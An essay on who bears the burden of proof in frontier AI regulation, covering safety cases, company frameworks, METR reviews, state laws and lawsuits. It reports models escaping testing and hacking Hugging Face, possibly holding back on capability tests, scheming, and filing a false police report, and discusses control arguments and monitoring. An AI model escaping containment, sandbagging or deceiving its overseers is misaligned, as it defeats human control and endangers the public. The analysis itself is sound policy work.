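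Developers need to learn as much as possible about that danger from existing models and isolated tests before they train a stronger model. This supports the licence only if the time it takes produces such knowledge. A review spent mostly waiting for a decision would cause the losses from delay in Acemoglu and Lensman's model without the benefit of learning.

### Overestimated catastrophes

Legislators who slow AI down because they fear great damage will slow it too much if they overestimate that damage. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) point out that Acemoglu and Lensman's model leaves out how anyone would estimate the damage in advance. They propose that a public agency or other body write a detailed story of a possible catastrophe, and that insurance underwriters then estimate its probability and the losses it would cause. The agency would combine these estimates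 with evidence from real events, publish the result and write another story.

The United States already does something like this for terrorism. A federal insurance programme has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb in Atlanta. The instructions specify the street corner, the time of day, the wind direction and the amount of radioactive caesium in the car.

Carpenter and colleagues argue that analysts who do not study imagined disasters will underestimate the danger, because they consider little beyond what has already happened. In their model, if such analysts have a 30% chance of noticing each imagined risk, and the imagined disasters carry an expected loss of 50 a year, the analysts miss 35 of it on average.

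But imagined disasters can also frighten people into overreacting. Carpenter and colleagues call a scenario a "red line event" if its expected loss is large enough to make a regulator prohibit or delay AI. They want one group to write the scenarios and a separate group of underwriters to estimate the odds, so that the underwriters can read a terrifying story sceptically and decide that it is very unlikely.

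For instance, suppose a regulator will stop AI if the expected loss exceeds 100 a year. The underwriters give a disaster with a loss of 10,000 a 0.5% chance each year, so the expected loss is 50. The writers then raise the disaster's loss to 100,000. If the underwriters leave the chance at 0.5%, the expected loss rises to 500 and the regulator stops AI. If they notice that many more things would have to go wrong, and lower the chance to 0.05%, the expected loss stays at 50. The underwriters have to consider whether a bigger disaster is less likely, though it is not always.

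The separation does not help if the underwriters are as anxious as the writers. They may raise a false alarm that someone who had never read the scenario would have avoided. Carpenter and colleagues find that such false alarms are more likely in the early rounds, when a single scenario has more influence on the overall estimate. Calm underwriters may also be wrong, because they usually check their estimates against insurance claims, and there are none for a disaster that has never happened.

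Carpenter and colleagues leave the benefits of AI out of their model, so it cannot show whether a measure does more good than harm. To use the method for the licence, the underwriters would have to estimate the chance of each disaster with and without the licence, because the threshold rule depends on the difference. The agency would also have to write scenarios in which the licence does harm, for example by letting a rival take the lead or delaying a treatment by two years, and the underwriters would have to read those just as sceptically.

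## Safety cases and the developer's burden of proof

Carpenter and colleagues want outsiders to imagine disasters and estimate their odds. In several hazardous industries, the company that builds or runs the system has to do that work first. It must write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The case contains claims the company wants a reviewer to accept, evidence such as test results, records and analyses, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. Engineers often draw it as a tree, with the main claim at the top, smaller claims below it and the evidence at the bottom.

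*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. After explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, regulations extended safety cases to offshore oil and gas in 1992. Carmakers, hospitals and managers of high-rise buildings now write them too.

If the law only sets detailed rules, an inspector who wants to stop a dangerous plant has to find a rule that the operator has broken. If the law requires a safety case, the inspector can reject one that leaves a danger unaddressed, without having to prove that the danger is real, so the operator has the burden of production. The operator also has the burden of persuasion if an inspector who still has doubts can keep the plant closed, but not if the operator may file its case and keep operating.

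### As low as reasonably practicable

British law requires operators to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Feakins and colleagues explain that a company may stop reducing a risk when the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. The test comes from a 1949 case about a miner who died when an unsupported underground roadway collapsed. The Court of Appeal weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to prevent it, and put the burden on the employer to show that these were grossly disproportionate to the risk.

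ALARP is stricter than the threshold rule for unequal errors, under which a measure is worth taking if the expected loss it prevents exceeds its cost. Suppose that isolating a model during training would cost £5 million and prevent an expected loss of £2 million. The developer would not have to isolate the model under the threshold rule. It would have to under ALARP if the regulator treated a cost of up to three times the benefit as proportionate, because the limit would then be £6 million. The law sets no fixed multiple, so the regulator has to use judgement.

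It is hard for a company to call a precaution impracticable when another company already takes it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI now monitors its most capable models during training, using about 20% extra computing power, and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. Under ALARP, a rival that declined to do the same would have to explain why the expense was grossly disproportionate for its own models.

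The ALARP test is hard to apply to human extinction. Feakins and colleagues note that even a negligible chance of extinction seems to make the severity infinite, and they think ALARP eases this difficulty. It does so only if people put a finite value on the loss. Otherwise no cost of reducing the risk is disproportionate, as in the argument from ruin. British regulators also set a ceiling, generally treating a worker's risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year as intolerable, whatever it would cost to reduce. There is no agreed ceiling for the risk of permanently losing control over AI.

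### A small case and a doubt that defeats it

Suppose a developer wants to release a model that knows enough biology to help someone make a weapon. One part of its safety case might look like this:

- Claim: the model will answer no more than 50 dangerous requests a year.
- Argument: a classifier, a program that screens requests, checks every conversation and blocks nearly all the dangerous ones.
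- Evidence: past records suggest 10,000 dangerous requests a year, and testers got only 0.2% of theirs past the classifier.

The expected number of dangerous answers is 10,000 × 0.002 = 20, so the claim seems to hold. A reviewer then discovers that the classifier doesn't screen requests from one group of business customers, who send 5% of the dangerous requests. The model would answer all 500 of that group's dangerous requests and about 19 of the other 9,500, for a total of about 519, which is more than ten times the limit.

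This doubt defeats the claim without contradicting the evidence. The classifier still blocks 99.8% of the dangerous requests it checks, but the argument wrongly assumed that it checks every conversation. Once the reviewer has found this specific gap, the developer has to repair the case, even if the reviewer cannot show that anyone has received dangerous help. For example, the developer could send all requests through the classifier and search its records for dangerous answers already given.

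*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity readers, describes a gap of this kind in Anthropic's own safeguards, an eleven-month lapse in classifier coverage that the company found only later. After disclosing it, Anthropic raised its past rating of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low".

### "It cannot" and "we would stop it"

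The biology example is what safety researchers call a control argument, where the model could do the harm but safeguards prevent it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from an inability argument, where the model lacks the dangerous capability, and an alignment argument, where the model is unlikely to attempt the harm. An inability argument is the simplest to check. If a model knows too little biology to help anyone make a weapon, a gap in the classifier does not matter.

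To support an inability argument, testers need a task that the model fails and that any model able to do the harm would pass. As models improve, they pass more of these tasks, and the developer can no longer cite failure as evidence of safety. A model that passes is not necessarily dangerous, because real harm may be harder than the test. METR (2026), a research group that assesses frontier models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, and METR could not set an upper limit on its abilities. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but the tests alone did not establish this.

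A model's failure on a capability test is also becoming harder to interpret. Testers may not have drawn out the model's full ability, or the model may have recognised the test and held back. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that their capabilities may change suddenly as they grow.

OpenAI's experience shows the risk of assuming that a model can't cause harm without checking. During testing, one of the company's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated the model's abilities.

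A developer that can no longer argue that its model is incapable of causing harm has to show that its safeguards work, which takes more evidence. This also gets harder as models become more capable, because they become more difficult to monitor, according to AISI.

### When a company cannot rule a danger out

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, including better protection against theft of the model and filters against its use for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company had not established that the model was capable enough to require these safeguards, but applied them because it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, which could use a computer to carry out tasks, as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. It did so as a precaution, without definitive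 evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Both companies thus put the burden of proof on the claim that the model was harmless. Their decisions were reasonable even on weak evidence, because a false alarm would do only modest harm, mainly some extra work and some refusals of legitimate questions about biology.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the policy behind the July decision, has two main capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model with High capability until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. A model with Critical capability must also have such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. An internal group of OpenAI's leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

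OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting this policy, most of which dated from 2023, because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. The policy's levels still applied in September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated a model as Critical for the first time. The company judged that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The designation meant that Astra needed stronger safeguards.

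Anthropic now publishes reports in which it argues how large the risks from its models are. The August 2026 report runs to 186 pages and covers misalignment (models acting on goals their developers did not intend), automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. But the consequences of failing to make the case have weakened. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a complaint by AI safety campaigner Nathan Calvin that the third version of Anthropic's policy dropped the company's commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about the risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin's description is right, Anthropic has accepted a burden of production without a burden of persuasion, because it has to present a case but can continue if the case fails to convince.

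The companies also set their own standards. Stelling and colleagues scored the published safety policies of 12 companies in 2025 against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most policies used phrases like "may consider" for actions such as pausing development. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. The scores cover written commitments, so a company may do better or worse in practice, and some have since changed their policies.

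A developer with such a policy defines what counts as safe enough, gathers the evidence and decides whether it has met its own definition. Some of the companies also measure risk relative to their competitors. Stelling and colleagues point out that this could let the whole industry lower its standards.

### Harms with a plausible causal pathway

Companies do not have to rule out every imaginable harm. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks a capability only if it can measure the capability and identify a causal pathway from it to severe harm. The harm must also be newly possible because of frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Meta's February 2025 framework similarly required a causal pathway, with threat scenarios that testers could simulate.

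This test applies at an earlier stage than the precautionary decisions of 2025, so the two need not conflict. First, someone has to explain how the harm could come about. If they can, the company then has to either show that its model cannot cause the harm or add safeguards. Walton proposed a similar order for deliberation, in which a critic gives a scintilla of evidence before the proposer has to answer. This order excludes mere possibilities without requiring critics to prove that a disaster is likely.

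Companies set no threshold for a danger if nobody has worked out how it would cause harm, and Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. The requirement that a danger be measurable can also exclude a serious danger because the tests for it are immature. In 2025 OpenAI placed models that copy themselves or undermine safeguards in a category for further research, without the thresholds it set for biology. It has since widened its coverage with a separate framework, published in May to meet new legal requirements, that includes loss of control (OpenAI, 2026).

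### METR's review of Anthropic's case

The misalignment section of Anthropic's August report is effectively a long safety case, though it isn't labelled as one. It rests on eight claims, which combine inability, alignment and control. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to act undetected. Another is that the models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere and is unknown to Anthropic. Anthropic bases this second claim on its experience with earlier models, its knowledge of how it trained these ones, and its tests. It considers its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model did have such misalignment, so its argument that catastrophe is unlikely depends mostly on the other claims.

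In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

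Their doubt about the methods matters because a reassuring result is good evidence only if a dangerous model would have produced a different one. Suppose a reviewer is 80% confident that the risk is low, and that the assessment gives a reassuring result 95% of the time when this is true. If it also gives one 5% of the time when the risk is high, a reassuring result raises the reviewer's confidence to about 99%. If it gives one 70% of the time when the risk is high, their confidence rises only to about 84%. METR gave no such figures, but the example shows how 186 pages of evidence could leave a reader little more certain.

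Whether Anthropic met its burden depends on the standard of proof. A best guess that the risk is low satisfies a preponderance of the evidence standard, but not one that requires the company to rule out misalignment with confidence. An outside body that had adopted the licence proposal without choosing a standard could read METR's review and still not know whether to approve the next model. METR's main reason also applies poorly to that model, which the developer would be training because it should be more capable.

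METR had judged a conclusion separately from the argument for it before. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. The argument relied partly on a survey of how people used the model, and METR criticised the survey's small sample and framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including METR's own tests. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again accepted that the catastrophic risk had been low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold in July.

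Anthropic's ratings became less reassuring over the same period. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from misaligned models "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, the company rated it "low".

An outside reviewer's independence depends on the terms of its access. For the October review, METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto or redact what METR published. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that Anthropic had since begun to give six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team, and that it had no veto over the publication of their risk analysis.

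METR's better access did not let the public check the evidence. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate reason, since the information might speed up a less careful rival, but readers then have to trust METR. An outside body with legal powers could see such evidence without publishing it, though the public would still have to trust that body.

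### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI moved towards safety cases in autumn 2026, while it was pausing some of its training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and incident investigations. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that it could yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because AI becomes complex in new ways at each level of capability.

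OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the measures the company had introduced by 18 November. OpenAI reviews a model before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI has its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These measures could support a control argument, and an outsider could test some of them, for example by ordering a halt and timing it.

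OpenAI has adopted much of what the licence would require, but it judges its own safety cases. Because it wants documentation before a training run continues, its approach would suit a licence that permitted training in small steps, though permission for the first step would still depend on predictions based on earlier models.

### Safe enough, and by what standard

A safety case has to meet a stated standard. It does not have to prove a model safe beyond all doubt, which critics rightly say is impossible. Engineers expect some risk to remain. They record what they did to reduce it, and a named "risk owner" decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it.

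Feakins and colleagues mention a result that could form part of such a case. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, reported that a training method could cut scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. A reviewer can check whether the rate is below 1% in a given set of tests, but whether that is safe enough depends on how often people use the model and what it could do. If the same rate held in ordinary use, a model doing a million tasks a day could scheme in up to 10,000 of them. The standard therefore has to cover possible harm as well as the test result, and the developer should commit to it before seeing the results.

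Anthropic could also address METR's criticism of its report. It could improve its monitoring, or plant known faults in a model and check whether its methods find the proportion of them it had stated in advance.

Feakins and colleagues complain instead that AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case without much of the method. Most of the AI literature they review concerns the decision to release a finished model, and the argument for safety is that testers found nothing wrong with it. Engineers in other industries start the safety case when they begin the design and update it until the system goes out of service. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its makers made throughout development, and the tests only confirm this. In a full case for an AI model, the developer would also explain, for instance, what it left out of the training data and why it chose a design whose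 reasoning people can read.

Critics also object to the arguments in safety cases. In one published template, researchers claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack and put evidence directly beneath the claim, with no argument to connect them. A reader can't tell why the system's failure in a hacking test should show that there is no risk at all. Other researchers want to turn safety cases into fixed standards, which would remove the flexibility that lets engineers fit each case to its system. Some write separate cases for separate stages of training, although a decision at one stage may create a danger at the next.

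OpenAI's guidelines partly answer the complaint about timing, because they apply during training. Anthropic's report also discusses how the company trained its models. Neither removes the danger that Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety", in which a company writes the case to confirm a decision it has already made. This danger became clear in Britain after a Nimrod patrol aircraft was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors. The people who wrote it had largely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

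One proposed remedy is for reviewers to also read a "risk case", in which someone argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as Britain's Ministry of Defence have rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. These are weak objections to using both. The people who write a developer's safety case usually want the model to go ahead, and they are less likely to find the customers whose requests bypass the classifier than someone whose job is to look for them.

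## The burden of proof in AI law and in calls for a halt

A developer that writes its own safety case can also decide that the case is good enough. Legislators could take over that decision, but so far they have mostly left it to developers. Three American states have passed laws requiring frontier developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risk, but none requires them to prove that a model is safe before training or releasing it. Campaigners for a halt want development to stop until someone supplies that proof, so they have to say what proof would be enough for development to resume.

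### Disclosure laws in three American states

California acted first. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed a milder bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). SB 1047 would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but SB 53 contains no such ban. The newsletter *AISN #63* describes SB 53 as an attempt to write into law the advice of a working group that Newsom convened after the veto. The group had recommended transparency, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

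*California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must write, publish and follow a framework that describes how they judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what they do about the danger. The law defines a catastrophe, roughly, as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. It leaves each developer to decide how likely a catastrophe must be before the developer has to stop, so the developer has a burden of production but no burden of persuasion.

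The state's Attorney General must prove that a developer broke its own framework or misled the public about catastrophic risk, and can sue for up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest developer with these duties. The more a developer promises in its framework, the easier it is to sue. A developer can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

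California's SB 53 uses the words "burden of proof" only in a clause about whistleblowers, and it sets no standard of proof for training a model. An employee who sues over retaliation must show by a preponderance of the evidence that speaking up contributed to the punishment. The developer must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway.

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft of a model or loss of control over it counts as such an incident only if someone is hurt or killed, or if the harm reaches the level of a catastrophe. Deception by a model can count without any injury, but only if it undermines the developer's controls outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Nobody was reported hurt when OpenAI's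 agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so whether OpenAI had to report the attack under this law would depend mainly on the deception clause.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 barred the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The replacement text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), drops that ban and follows California's law closely, with a shorter, 72-hour deadline for incident reports and fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The final law also omits the outside audits in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes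 AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

The New York act bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This clause resembles the licence proposal, but the statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so a developer could file it truthfully without knowing how to control its next model.

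Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents this as a move from disclosure to verification. The annual audits begin in 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*), and the auditor must have expertise in the safety of frontier models (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The bill's text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and bars the developer from making payment depend on the result.

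The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties, which include following its own framework. This is a much weaker finding than that the model is safe. Suppose a framework allows release unless a model helps more than half of a group of novices complete a dangerous laboratory task. If testers find that it helps 45% of them and the company releases it, the auditor can report full compliance. Audits are still useful because an auditor would catch a company that ignored its own rules or claimed safeguards that were never put in place, but someone else would have to judge whether 45% is too many.

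### Europe's presumption and Amodei's two wordings

The European Union's AI Act reverses the burden of proof on one narrow point. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, so its developer must test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These duties apply unless the developer persuades the European Commission, with "sufficiently substantiated" arguments, that its model is an exception.

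The presumption determines only who has to follow the rules. A developer does not need the Commission's approval before it trains or releases a general-purpose model. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk if the Commission's own evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern, and can restrict or recall a model where necessary, but it has to make the case for doing so. A voluntary code of practice published in 2025 comes closer to a licence. Developers that sign it agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, using criteria they set themselves, and to explain that judgement in a report to the EU's AI Office.

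For certain narrower uses, such as software that screens job applicants, the Act requires the provider to show that a system meets the rules before selling it, usually through the provider's own assessment. These duties are the part of the Act that most resembles product approval, but an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

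The Act also focuses on models that companies put on the European market, but the Hugging Face attack came from experimental models. According to a Euronews report linked in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about agents that hacked outside organisations, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies.

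In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed stricter rules for the United States in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He called for mandatory outside testing of models above a threshold of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model's release. Amodei compared this to the certification of aircraft.

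Amodei describes the government's power to block a release in two ways that place the burden of proof differently. He first writes that the government should block or reverse a release if a model does "not meet high standards of safety". In his list of proposals, it may do so if someone has determined, in light of the outside tests, that the model presents "unacceptable risks". The difference matters when tests are inconclusive. METR's October review of Anthropic's report, for example, judged the risk low only as a best guess. A regulator relying on that review could block the model under the first wording, because nobody had shown that it met the standard, but would have to let it through under the second, because nobody had shown that the risk was unacceptable.

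The comparison with aircraft supports the first wording, because a manufacturer has to show that a new design is safe before airlines can fly passengers in it. A legislator drafting the bill would have to choose between the two wordings. Under either wording, the government could block only the release of a model, so the rule would come too late to stop a model that escaped during training.

| Scheme | Who has to show what | To whom | Standard | What happens if they fail |
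|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The developer, what its framework is and that it follows it | The public and a state emergency office | The developer's own framework | The Attorney General can sue, and has to prove a violation |
| New York RAISE Act | The same, plus who owns the company | The public and a state financial regulator | The developer's own framework | The same, with higher fines for repeat violations |
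| Illinois SB 315 | The same, plus compliance with the law | An auditor that the developer hires | Substantial compliance | A published audit report and possible fines |
| EU AI Act, exemption | The developer, that its large model poses no systemic risk | The European Commission | Sufficiently substantiated arguments | The duties for risky models apply |
| EU AI Act, mitigation order | The Commission, that a model raises concern | The developer, and the courts if it appeals | Serious and substantiated concern | The developer need not change the model |
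| Amodei, first wording | The developer, that the model is safe | Outside testers and the government | "High standards", not defined | No release |
| Amodei, second wording | The government, that the model is too dangerous | The developer, and presumably the courts | "Unacceptable risks", not defined | The release goes ahead |
| Licence proposal | The developer, that people can control the model | An outside body | Not yet set | No training |

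Only the European exemption, Amodei's first wording and the licence make the developer lose when the evidence is inconclusive, and only the licence does so before training. The state laws still help someone who wants a licence, because they produce some of the evidence an outside body would need. Voluntary promises help less. The White House accord that OpenAI and Anthropic signed on 29 September 2026 calls for companies to commission outside safety checks but has no mandatory timeline or sanction, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

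### Four calls to stop

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked all developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. If developers did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Developers and independent experts would use the pause to write shared protocols to make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". This wording applies the standard of proof from criminal trials and places the burden on the developer. No leading developer announced a pause in response.

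The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) is shorter and has no time limit. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that people will develop it safely and controllably. It would not restrict weaker systems, so it would bar less than the licence does in the near term. It is stricter than the licence on superintelligence, because a single developer with a good safety case could not get permission for its own model.

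ControlAI, a London-based campaign group, works mainly through legislators. By the end of 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. That call barely addresses who should bear the burden of proof. The group's founder, Andrea Miotti, had been more specific in *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, Bilge and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that governments prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years and license the training of powerful models below that level.

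On 12 November 2026 four American nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a San Francisco court to seek a halt. EconoTimes reports that they want an order stopping these companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than their best on the day of filing, and from letting AI systems run research towards such systems on their own. The first restriction resembles the licence proposal, but includes no licence that would let companies proceed.

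In court the nonprofits have the burden of persuasion, and they try to meet it partly with statements by the companies and their executives. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, saying in 2015 that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", and Amodei putting the chance that things go "really, really badly" at about 25%. It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors that a catastrophe caused by AI might be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover.

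These statements are awkward for the companies, because executives seldom gain by exaggerating the dangers of their own products to investors. The statements are weaker as proof of danger, because Amodei's 25% is one person's judgement and things could go really badly in many ways that don't involve a loss of control. The plaintiffs also accept what the executives say about the danger but reject what they say about managing it. This is defensible, since an admission against one's own interest is usually more credible than a reassurance, but the judge may want evidence that doesn't come from interviews.

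The complaint describes the Hugging Face attack and later incidents, including an Anthropic model's false report to police in Philadelphia, and alleges that the companies have no reliable method of controlling their systems. That allegation is much easier to prove than a coming catastrophe, but the nonprofits must also show that imperfect control justifies a ban on all more capable systems. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) quotes their argument that no other industry may treat its own unsafe products as inevitable. However, courts usually order the maker of an unsafe product to fix or withdraw it, and seldom forbid the maker to design a better one. As of 13 November, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling.

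Two state lawsuits seek less. One of them, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, is about the Hugging Face attack itself. It alleges that hundreds of agents took part over roughly two and a half days, that OpenAI had missed earlier signs of their escape, and that the attack was foreseeable. The state has to prove what happened and that OpenAI was careless. Courts routinely decide such questions, and the state can win without any forecast about superintelligence.

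Florida's request is the closest to the licence proposal in any court. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a judge in September to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* (Kveglis, 2026) says the order would last until additional safety measures are in place. Uthmeier argues that OpenAI cannot properly regulate its own technology, according to *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026). The order would cover only one company, so the argument about less careful rivals applies fully to it.

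### Whether a halt could end

A halt is a permanent ban if nobody can meet the condition for lifting it, and some proposals come much closer to this than others.

| Proposal | What would end the halt | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | At least six months, and protocols that make systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt | Developers and outside experts, or governments |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Broad scientific consensus on safety, and strong public buy-in | Not specified |
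| *A Narrow Path*, 2024 | 20 years | Governments |
| Nonprofits' suit, 2026 | A change in the facts or the law that persuades the court | A judge |
| Florida's request, 2026 | Additional safety measures | A judge |

A time limit is the only condition certain to be met, but 20 years could pass without anyone learning to control a superintelligence. *A Narrow Path* relies on governments to use the time to build institutions and fund the science. If they don't, they will face the same choice in 20 years, probably with much cheaper computing power.

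Engineers might be able to show that a model is "safe beyond a reasonable doubt" if it runs in isolation and could do little harm by escaping. For a model more capable than any in existence, the standard is close to the near-certainty that Taleb and colleagues demand, and a single unexplained escape from a sandbox would probably be enough for reasonable doubt. The letter's signatories expected to write suitable protocols in six months. That now looks very optimistic, since three years later OpenAI still doubted that it could make safety cases as rigorous as those for aircraft.

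Requiring scientific consensus has the advantage that no company can meet the condition by assessing its own systems. Scientists have reached broad consensus on the safety of vaccines and the human causes of climate change, but they had decades of data on both. Under the prohibition, they would have to agree on the safety of something nobody had built, using theory and tests on weaker systems. They would also have to agree that people *will* build it safely, which is a prediction about companies and governments as much as about technology.

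The term "broad" needs a number, or at least a procedure. Suppose it means 90% of AI researchers, and 15% of them believe that nobody could ever control a superintelligence. No result would lift the prohibition unless it persuaded some of that 15%. If "broad" means 60%, researchers employed by the developers might supply much of the majority. Someone would also have to decide who counts as an expert, and people on both sides would fight over the list. A standing panel like the one behind Bengio and colleagues' survey could report where scientists agree, but governments would still have to decide whether there was enough agreement to lift the prohibition.

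Public buy-in is a different kind of condition because it requires consent, and people may refuse something perfectly safe because they don't want to live with it. In a poll the institute published alongside the statement, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever. Proof would change some of their minds but not others. The statement's supporters can argue that the public should be able to refuse even after safety is proven, since everyone would have to live with the result. Opponents can reply that patients who need a cure have not consented to the halt either.

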